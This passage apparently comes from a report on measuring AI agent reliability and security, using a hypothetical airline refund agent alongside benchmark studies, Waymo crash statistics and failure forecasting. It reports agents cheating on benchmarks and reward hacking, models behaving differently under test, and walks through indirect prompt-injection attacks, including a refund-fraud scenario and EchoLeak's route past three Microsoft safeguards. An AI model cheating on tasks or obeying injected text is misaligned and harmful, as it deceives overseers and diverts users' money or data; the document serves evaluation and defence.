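Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. From τ-bench, the team used the airline section, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings and issue refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. An agent passes a τ-bench task if the database ends up in the correct state.

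Rabanser and colleagues ran each agent five times on every task. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where the model allowed it. Even at zero, small differences in how the provider's computers carry out the calculations can change the output. They note that an agent might need a higher temperature to reach its best accuracy, and that their scores may overestimate its reliability at that setting.

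To test prompt robustness, the team had GPT-4o reword each task five times, using the kinds of typos, abbreviations and fragments that real customers write. To test environment robustness, they renamed data fields and changed date formats. To test fault robustness, they injected timeouts, server errors and similar faults into tool calls with a probability of 0.2. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the run for violations.

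The fault test was milder than its fault probability of 0.2 suggests. In the paper's pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30, 50 and then 70 percent. All three retries fail about one time in ten, so only about 2 percent of calls have a lasting fault.

### What the study found

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but reliability rose slowly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, lists agents with accuracies from 16.7 to 80.0 percent, but their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

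Agents remained inconsistent, with outcome consistency ranging from 0.55 to 0.87. The least accurate agent scored 0.80, mostly from tasks it failed every time. Agents repeated the same mix of actions more consistently (0.77 to 0.90) than the same order (0.58 to 0.78). Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a large model can solve a task in more ways and does not always use the same one.

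Most agents coped well with faults and changed formats, though this must be partly because the fault test was mild. Rewording requests caused more trouble. Prompt robustness ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, so the most sensitive agent lost roughly a quarter of its accuracy when users worded the same request differently. The losses were larger on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline's tools leave an agent few ways to act on a misreading, whereas on the open web it can start an entirely different search. If so, the refund agent may be somewhat less sensitive to rewording.

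Calibration improved the most. Scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.93, with recent Claude models among the best, but on τ-bench nearly all agents were still badly overconfident. Discrimination improved much less and ranged from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent, at 80.0 percent, scored 0.54 on discrimination, so its confidence gave almost no sign of which tasks it had failed. An airline using that agent would miss many of its mistakes if it sent only low-confidence refunds to clerks.

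Recent models broke fewer rules, and the best complied in 99 percent of tasks. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. This supports the remedy in the airline's failure table, which is to have ordinary software do the arithmetic.

### What the scores leave out

Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. With only 26 airline tasks, a single task changes the accuracy by almost four percentage points. The team also used only one scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools, for each benchmark. The same model might do better or worse in the airline's own software.

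The safety scores depend on GPT-4o, which is older than most of the models it judged and can miss violations or report ones that didn't occur. The severity scale is also lenient. The team instructed GPT-4o to rate the exposure of personal data as high severity, at 6 to 8 out of 10, but then counted scores above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium, with a weight of 0.5.

None of the tests involved an attacker. An agent that handles typos and timeouts may still follow an injected instruction, which has to be tested separately. Five runs per task are also far too few to detect a failure that happens once in ten thousand requests.

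Rabanser and colleagues offer their measures, including the overall score, as a working substitute for R(t), the probability of working without failure for a stated period, because a general-purpose agent has no fixed set of demands over which to calculate it. The airline is better placed because it has already stated its operating conditions. It could replay a few hundred past requests in a copy of its booking system, five times each and in several wordings. The results would be evidence of how the agent performs under the conditions it will face, which Pan and colleagues require for any reliability claim.

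### Agents that cheat

A success rate is also only meaningful if the agent did the work. The Princeton team found that its agents could read GAIA's correct answers in a stored file, and in many cases agents went straight to a website that hosts them. The team blocked access to both before publishing its final results.

Reward hacking is exploiting a weakness in how a task is scored instead of completing the task. If an airline judged its refund agent by the number of cases it closed, the agent might close cases without solving them. Repeated runs would not reveal the problem, because an agent that exploits the weakness every time gets a perfect pass^k score.

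Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, launched a public tracker of such behaviour on 1 December 2026. The company also does private evaluations for AI developers, but it pays for the public tests itself. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the rates of cheating across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
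|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the target rate of cheating should be very close to zero, because agents have chances to cheat many times a day. If a hundred of the airline's daily requests offered such a chance, and the refund agent cheated as often as it did in the tests, it would cheat just under once a day at the lowest rate measured and about 63 times a day at the highest.

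Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate at 11 percent, and the next best model, Muse Spark 1.3, cheated 39 percent of the time, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Britain's AI Security Institute uses a language model to look for cheating in its own evaluations, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. The airline can use these figures to rule out the worst models, but it would need its own scenarios to predict how often its agent will cheat.

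### Whether capability makes reliability measures redundant

Rabanser and colleagues discuss an objection to measuring reliability separately from capability. The objection is that a model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent and can be certain of every answer without being wrong, so developers only need to keep making models more capable.

Good evidence supports a weaker version of this claim. On the Princeton dashboard, the six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compared a weaker model, Luna, with a stronger one, Sol, at finding the causes of software failures, with three attempts at each case. Sol was mostly just more consistent. It solved only 2 to 7 percentage points more cases at least once, but the share of cases solved in some attempts and not in others fell from 32–36 percent with Luna to 7–8 percent with Sol.

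The dashboard's link between accuracy and reliability comes partly from how reliability is scored. An agent that correctly reports a 50 percent chance of success on every task gets a Brier score of 0.75, and one that correctly reports 90 percent gets 0.91, although neither can tell which tasks it will fail. Predictability accounts for about three quarters of the difference between the dashboard's most and least reliable agents. Consistency and robustness, which depend less directly on accuracy, differ far less between those agents.

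Rabanser and colleagues reply that the objection holds only at perfect accuracy, and that models are far from it on realistic tasks. Below perfect accuracy, two equally accurate agents can fail in different ways, one always on the same tasks and the other unpredictably. In *New Paper*, an essay on an early version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that unpredictable failures would stop mattering for unsupervised high-stakes work at an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.999 percent. An agent that accurate, handling a thousand refund requests a day, would fail between once a day and once every hundred days. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that accuracy. They concede that a straight-line projection of their early results would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be about as hard as the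 one before.

People also tend to give better models harder work, which makes the results inconsistent again. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent that attempted 87 difficult tasks five times each solved 24 at least once but only 12 every time. Longer tasks have a similar effect, since every extra step is another chance to fail. *Beyond pass@1* reports that, across 23,392 runs, reliability fell more than proportionally as tasks became longer and more complex. The airline can therefore infer little from Sol's steadiness about how Sol would do on a task that is hard for it.

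Developers can also make a model more reliable without greatly expanding what it can do. Milletarì and Kundu compared a version of the open model Qwen-3.8-27b before and after extra training on business tasks such as retail and banking support. Average success rose in all five areas, by 4 to 15 percentage points. But the two versions had no statistically clear difference in pass@5, and their pass@20 was almost the same. The training seems mainly to have made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already sometimes solve. The averages alone would not have shown whether the model had instead learned to solve new tasks. Although the banking average rose, the success rate fell on 28 of the 104 banking tasks. Some of those drops may be due to chance.

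For safety, the objection fails even when accuracy is perfect. In one of the paper's examples, an airline agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller gave a booking reference. The caller is the real customer, so the database ends up in the right state and τ-bench would count this as a success. An agent could score 100 percent this way and still give anyone who guesses a customer's booking reference access to that customer's account.

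## How much testing it takes to show that failures are rare

A few hundred test requests can show how consistently the refund agent works, but they will probably miss a mistake that it makes once in 10,000 requests. If the agent handles a thousand requests a day, a customer would encounter that mistake about every ten days. The airline can calculate how many tests it needs before it can call such a mistake rare.

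### The rule of three

Suppose the agent fails on each request with the same probability p, and the requests are independent. The chance of no failure in n requests is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper limit for p after a clean test, the airline looks for the failure rate at which a clean test would have been only 5 percent likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

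p ≈ 3/n

After n independent trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 1,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 7 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 8 years |

The airline can test faster by running the agent in a copy of its booking system. If a test conversation takes a minute, a hundred copies of the agent can complete 30,000 in five hours. A person or program must then check every outcome. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), which analyzes flight software and other life-critical programs, notes that checking often takes longer than running the test. If the checker catches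 only half the failures, the bound on the failure rate doubles to 6/n.

The 95 percent is the chance that the test catches an agent that fails once in 10,000 requests, not the chance that the agent is reliable enough. An agent with that failure rate has a 5 percent chance of getting through 30,000 requests without a failure. A better agent can easily fail the same test. One that fails once in 30,000 requests has only a 37 percent chance of passing, and one that fails once in 100,000 has a 74 percent chance. To support the same claim, the airline needs about 47,000 requests if it plans to tolerate one failure and about 63,000 if it plans to tolerate two.

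Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask instead how likely a system with a clean record is to stay clean. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the system has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After handling 30,000 requests without a failure, the refund agent has a 97 percent chance of handling the next 1,000 without one, but only a 50 percent chance of doing so for the next 30,000.

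### One failure in a billion hours

The refund agent's target is modest compared with those in aviation. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even under that requirement, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

By the rule of three, showing that a computer fails at most once per billion hours would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli consider a similar system, with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour flight. On average, the first failure would take 1.14 million years to appear with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten copies, so testing alone cannot show that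 a system meets the requirement.

Redundancy does not remove the need for extensive testing, because separately written versions of a program may not fail independently. Suppose three teams each write a version and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million inputs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

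Feasible testing also cannot confirm that joint failures are rare enough. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so two versions that failed independently would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure.

Littlewood and Strigini also consider other evidence engineers might bring, such as a good record with similar products, which helps but not enough. A tester who runs a system for a thousand hours and concludes that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours must essentially have believed that before the test.

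### What Waymo's miles show

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied this kind of reasoning to self-driving cars. It used a death rate for human drivers of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its own death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports this figure, and the rule of three gives the same result. Kalra and Paddock concluded that such demonstrations could take the fleets of the time tens or hundreds of years, and that test-driving alone could not prove safety before release.

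By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is almost Kalra and Paddock's distance, but Waymo covered it while running a taxi service, so the evidence came after release. Those miles also included a fatal crash. In September 2025, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. Counting even one death, regardless of who caused it, raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to detect a difference in fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately.

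For less severe crashes, which are more common, the evidence is much stronger. Waymo gives these rates per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers in the same areas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The top row comes from about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap this wide.

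Results for single cities need more care because some cover too few miles. Waymo had no crashes with a serious injury in 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles. The rule of three puts the upper bound on its crash rate there at 0.045 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. Waymo also had no such crashes in Atlanta, but it drove only 8.6 million miles there, so the upper bound is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22. At that human rate, there would be about a 15 percent chance of driving the same distance without such a crash.

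Waymo adjusts the human crash figures for where its cars drive but not for the time of day, so an outside check matters. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind that people would typically report to the police. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the study covered about 50 million driverless miles and found 81 percent fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4 percent above the human rate, though the sample was small.

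### Why failures need a denominator

The institute could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies do not have to disclose their driverless mileage. Without the mileage, you can't tell from a crash count how often a car crashes. Engineers use the term "exposure" for the amount of use over which they count failures. For an agent, they can measure it in requests, hours or tool calls.

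Suppose the airline's refund agent pays 12 wrong refunds in 10,000 requests in March and 20 in 25,000 in April. The error rate fell from 1.2 to 0.8 per thousand requests, although the count alone would suggest that quality declined. Comparing the rates could still mislead if April's customers asked simpler questions.

Pan and colleagues use exposure in this way to ask whether the self-driving cars behind the 479 Californian disengagements improved over the two years of the record. For each of the four companies, they model the number of disengagements N in month t as

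N ~ Poisson(e^(α + βt) × x)

Here x is the number of miles driven that month, α sets the company's starting rate and β sets how that rate changes each month. Waymo's β is −0.021. Since e^(−0.021) is 0.979, its estimated rate fell by about 2 percent a month.

The Poisson distribution describes events that occur independently at a given rate, and its variance equals its mean. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as that, with a ratio of 2.03. Pan and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the standard error of the slope by the square root of the ratio:

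0.011 × √2.03 ≈ 0.016

With the smaller standard error, Waymo's slope is almost two standard errors below zero and looks like weak evidence of improvement. With the larger one, it is only 1.3 standard errors below zero and is indistinguishable from no change. The same correction for all four companies gives:

| Company | Slope β | Corrected standard error | Monthly change, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
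| Waymo | −0.021 | 0.016 | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | −0.072 | 0.012 | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | −0.146 | 0.042 | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | +0.008 | 0.023 | −4% to +5% |

Cruise and Pony AI clearly improved on this measure. Waymo may have improved too, since its interval includes a fall of 5 percent a month, but the data are not enough to show that it did. Pan and colleagues conclude that people monitoring Waymo should keep watching instead of reporting progress. The correction widens the error but doesn't explain the extra variation, which could come from new routes, changes in the fleet or months in which events clustered. The model also combines all of a company's cars, although individual cars may differ.

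The refund agent would need the same correction. If one outdated page caused a dozen wrong refunds and the airline counted them as independent events, it would be too confident that the agent had become worse, or that deleting the page had made it better.

### Accelerated testing

Pan and colleagues describe three ways to find failures sooner than they would appear in ordinary use: running more tasks in the same time, giving the system harder inputs, or putting it in a harsher environment, such as one where tools time out.

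Running test tasks back to back saves the most time when a system is normally idle between inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing for their one-in-a-billion requirement would take 1.3 years instead of more than a million years. Flight controls already process ten or more inputs a second, so there is little idle time to remove.

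Testing on harder inputs can save the airline a great deal of work if it knows how common those inputs are. Suppose one request in 500 is a bereavement claim. The airline would need 1.5 million ordinary requests to see 3,000 such claims, but it can write 3,000 varied test claims itself. If the agent handles them all correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate for these claims is 1 in 1,000. Bereavement claims then add at most one failure per 500,000 requests to the overall rate.

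This calculation doesn't work for inputs of unknown frequency, such as unusual combinations of tool faults. Littlewood and Strigini see a more basic problem, which is that software responds to stress differently from mechanical parts. A part that survives a more stressful environment can be expected to cope with a normal one, because its behaviour changes smoothly with stress. Software fails on specific combinations of events, and more load doesn't necessarily make those combinations more likely. They therefore regard stress testing of software mainly as a debugging aid. Pan and colleagues use accelerated tests in a way that fits this view, to see how a system degrades and whether people can detect the failure, contain it and recover.

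### Reliability growth

Developers normally fix the faults they find, so the failure rate should fall during testing. Reliability growth models fit a curve to the falling rate and use that curve to predict the rate after the latest fix.

Butler and Finelli examine a program that initially failed on almost every input. Successive repairs lowered its failure probability to 0.107, then 0.0026, and eventually 0.00077. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these probabilities implies that each repair cuts the probability to about a quarter of its previous value. Even if this trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation requirement, and the last would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take an expected 340,000 years.

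Testing also has diminishing returns at ordinary levels of reliability. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the testing of a command and control system. After the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After the 130th, the ratio had risen to 70. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so developers remove them early and the rare ones remain. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

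Most growth models also assume that repairs work. A bad repair can add a fault worse than the one it removes, and Littlewood and Strigini think the only way to rule this out is to run the repaired system for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. If the airline rewrites the agent's instructions after a wrong refund, it can't delete that failure from its record and still count the 29,000 clean trials before it, because the new wording may have changed how the agent handles other requests.

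### Forecasting failures that the tests did not contain

The rule of three uses only whether each trial passed or failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, gets more information from a small test by measuring how likely each message is to cause a failure. A language model can reply differently to the same message, so one message that passes a single trial might fail once in fifty tries, and another once in a million. The paper calls this chance the message's elicitation probability.

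Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test message, by sampling many replies or by reading off the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful text.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of messages that score at least as high.
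4. Extend the line to the number of messages expected in deployment.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The theory implies that −ln p for the worst message shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of messages grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 messages has a one-in-a-million chance of making the refund agent pay out on a stranger's booking, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance. Then −ln p has halved, from 13.8 to 6.9. If it keeps halving, the worst of 10,000 messages has a 3 percent chance and the worst of 100,000 has an 18 percent chance. A developer could therefore predict failures at larger scale even if every test message had passed on a single try.

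Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their test sizes, 72 percent were that close, but others missed by far more, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false reassurance, and the simpler method underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the new method.

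In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of calculating the probability of one fixed text, and the typical error was only a factor of about 1.5. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) and multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. They forecast how likely the worst prompt was to produce the bad choice, and were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no prompt in the test set had pushed that probability above one half, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

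These results make the method useful as an early warning, but a factor of ten is too coarse for a precise promise about refunds. The forecasts depend on just ten messages, and Jones and colleagues checked them only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. Sampling a hundred replies to each of 1,000 messages also takes 100,000 runs, more than three times the number the rule of three requires to rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000. The method is worthwhile mainly when developers can read the model's probabilities directly, or stop sampling early from messages that are clearly harmless.

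### Where the statistics break down

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. If the airline collects its 30,000 clean requests from live traffic and updates the model every month, the evidence will be out of date about when it is complete. Waymo pools crashes from all its software releases because each release has too few miles on its own, and it relies on a separate safety review before releasing a new version. Its record therefore describes the service over several years, and the current version could be better or worse. Past successes are some evidence that the next version will succeed. If nothing else is known, a formula in Littlewood and Strigini puts the probability at (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successful versions. After ten good updates, the eleventh still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target.

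The tests also have to resemble real use. Thirty thousand requests from a quiet May contain few from passengers stranded by a snowstorm, and a storm could bring thousands of such requests in a day. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that nobody knew how to use reliability measured in one environment to predict reliability in another.

Dependent trials provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If the 30,000 test requests are 600 questions, each reworded 50 times, and the agent tends to get all versions of a question right or all of them wrong, the airline has closer to 600 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 10,000.

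More trials do not help if the agent behaves differently in tests. Test bookings may contain made-up names or past dates, and a model might respond to such clues even though nobody trained it to. A test with no failures would then put an upper limit on the failure rate only for requests that look like tests. The airline can make testing closer to real use by letting the agent work on live messages while clerks approve every refund, although the approval step is also a clue.

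Attackers do not choose inputs at random, so the rule of three puts no limit on how often they succeed. Jones and colleagues tested only adversaries who do not adjust their requests to the model's answers, and they acknowledge that real ones may. Testers can instead search for bad inputs, using software that rewords a message until it causes a failure. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can miss a failure if it covers the wrong inputs, and can find failures too rare to occur in practice. But even a very rare failure matters if an attacker is also searching for it.

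## How security holes arise in AI systems

An attacker who wants money from an airline's refund agent can use several methods, the best known of which is prompt injection. Attackers can also tamper with the model's training data, the documents and notes it consults, or the software around it. Some of these weaknesses are programming mistakes that a developer can correct. Prompt injection is harder to remove because it comes from the way language models process text.

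### One stream of text

When a customer writes to the refund agent, the software joins the airline's instructions, the message, the booking and the fare rules into one long text. The model splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "refund" gets the same embedding whether the airline or a fraudster wrote it. The model then combines information from all the tokens to predict what comes next, including any calls to the refund tool.

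Developers label the parts of a model's input as instructions, user messages or tool output, and train models to respect the labels. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful but not a hard security boundary. Researchers writing on AIhub say security holes also arise because training teaches models to follow instructions anywhere in their input.

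Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much role labels affect a model. They put identical passages of web text under each of five labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then gave a model text that sounded like a user's request but was labelled as tool output. The classifier rated it 88 percent user and 9 percent tool. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where this confusion was lowest to 70 percent where it was highest. An attacker therefore doesn't need to tamper with the labels if the text sounds like it comes from someone with authority.

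Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, derive a limit on how well any detector could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking at the model's internal representations. If the two kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, even the best detector gets 1 percent of cases wrong. They conclude that a model of this design cannot guarantee that its decisions about tools depend only on what a text means, and never on how someone has encoded it. For the deeper layers of a model, however, they assume the overlap instead of proving it. Their result also does not predict how often attacks will succeed, and it does not apply where separate software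 authorises each tool call.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection. Most programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL. Suppose the airline's old website looked up bookings by pasting whatever the customer typed into an SQL command. A fraudster could type text that the database would treat as a further command, and so read or change other people's bookings.

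Parameterised queries fix this. The website sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the customer's text separately. The database has already fixed the structure of the command, so it treats anything in the blank as a value, even if it looks like SQL. As *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains, this works because SQL, unlike ordinary language, has a grammar that lets software separate commands from data.

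In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C warns security professionals that the resemblance between the two attacks is misleading. A language model only predicts the next token, so labels and training impose a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks. Prompt injection may therefore never be fully removed in the way SQL injection can be.

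David C prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an attacker tricks into using its special privileges on the attacker's behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable". He advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and not to use a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after many websites had gone online without protection, and it took a decade of breaches before safer defaults became common. David C fears the same will happen as companies add AI to their products.

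The refund agent is also hard to secure because customers are supposed to influence what it does. It should usually act on an instruction like "Please refund my flight", so the airline can't tell the model to ignore every instruction from outside. Instead, the agent has to work out which requests this customer is entitled to make. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that even a perfect separation of instructions from data would leave an agent vulnerable, since false data can corrupt the details of a tool call. For example, a forged receipt containing no instructions could lead the agent to refund 900 euros instead of 90.

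### The case for expecting models to resist

An airline may not need perfect prevention if successful attacks become rare enough, and recent test results support this view. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser test scenarios. In a broader test by Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time, down from 5.5 percent with Opus 4.8.

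Researchers have also tried to build the missing boundary between instructions and data into the model. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embedding of every token that arrives as data, so the same word has one embedding in an instruction and another in a document. An attacker can't fake the difference, because the surrounding software decides which text counts as data. The average attack success rate across several small models fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent on one benchmark and from 45 to 36 percent on another, with little loss of usefulness and no training on attacks. The remaining successes suggest that a model can receive a clear signal that text is data and still follow instructions in it.

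The perfect score for Opus 5 depended on two safeguards around the model, one that scans incoming text and one that blocks dangerous actions. Without them, attacks succeeded 3.7 percent of the time. Even with them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2.3 percent on the success rate for 129 independent scenarios. That bound does not apply to an attacker who searches for a weak scenario.

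Results also differ sharply between settings. VentureBeat describes tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, which resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it worked through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, rising to 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered that to 57.1 percent. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark, while Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. The airline therefore can't assume that a good score on one test will carry over to handling refunds.

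The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that OpenAI trains its agents against an automated attacker that learns from each attempt, but that the company still considers firm guarantees "challenging". The evidence supports choosing a model that resists injection well, but not letting that model alone decide where the airline's money goes.

### An injected message in the refund agent

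The fraudster does not have to talk to the refund agent. An honest customer can deliver the attack without knowing it:

1. Untrusted text arrives. A customer asks for a refund and attaches a cancellation notice from a travel website that a fraudster runs. The notice contains a passage written like a note from the airline's payments staff, which gives a different card for the refund. The text is too faint for the customer to see.
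2. The model reads it as an instruction. The software places the notice beside the airline's own rules, and the passage sounds like one of them. The model adds the new card to its plan.
3. A permitted tool acts. The agent calls the refund tool with the customer's real booking number, the correct amount and the fraudster's card. The tool checks whether the agent may issue refunds, and it may.
4. Harm follows. The fraudster gets the money, and the log shows a refund of the right amount on a valid booking.

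Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The rule that refunds go only to the original card would stop the payment. Checking that the booking belongs to the customer in the chat would not, because the booking is theirs.

*Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a hole of this kind in Google's assistant Gemini. The attacker put text in a calendar invitation, where it had no effect until the user asked an innocent question about the day's meetings. The user saw only a harmless answer, but Gemini also wrote a summary of the user's private meetings into a new calendar event. In many company set-ups, the attacker could read that event.

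### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could use it to steal confidential data by sending a single email. They named the hole EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

The attack took the same path as the false cancellation notice. An email with hidden instructions arrived in an employee's inbox. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its search software fetched the email along with internal documents. The model followed the instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's program then tried to load the image, which sent the details to the attacker.

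Programs often load images automatically, so the employee did not have to click anything or even open the email. Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak* that Copilot could not send emails on its own. It could still send data out, because displaying an image from the web means contacting another computer. The airline should check for similar channels, since a chat window that loads images could leak data even if the agent has no tool for sending it.

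The attack got past all three of Microsoft's safeguards. A classifier looked for injected instructions, but the email read like an ordinary business request to a person. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed one way of writing them. A list of approved sites blocked images from unknown addresses, but a Microsoft service on the list fetched outside content and so relayed the data. The researchers could work on these safeguards one at a time.

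*EchoLeak*, a summary by Aim Labs, which discovered the flaw, states that the attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history, files it had fetched and the names of users and organisations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The details became public in June. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously.

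Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's changes strip certain links and images from outside content and reportedly let organisations restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. These changes make it harder for attackers to get instructions into Copilot and data out of it, but the model can still treat text in an email as an instruction.

### Poisoned data, documents and memories

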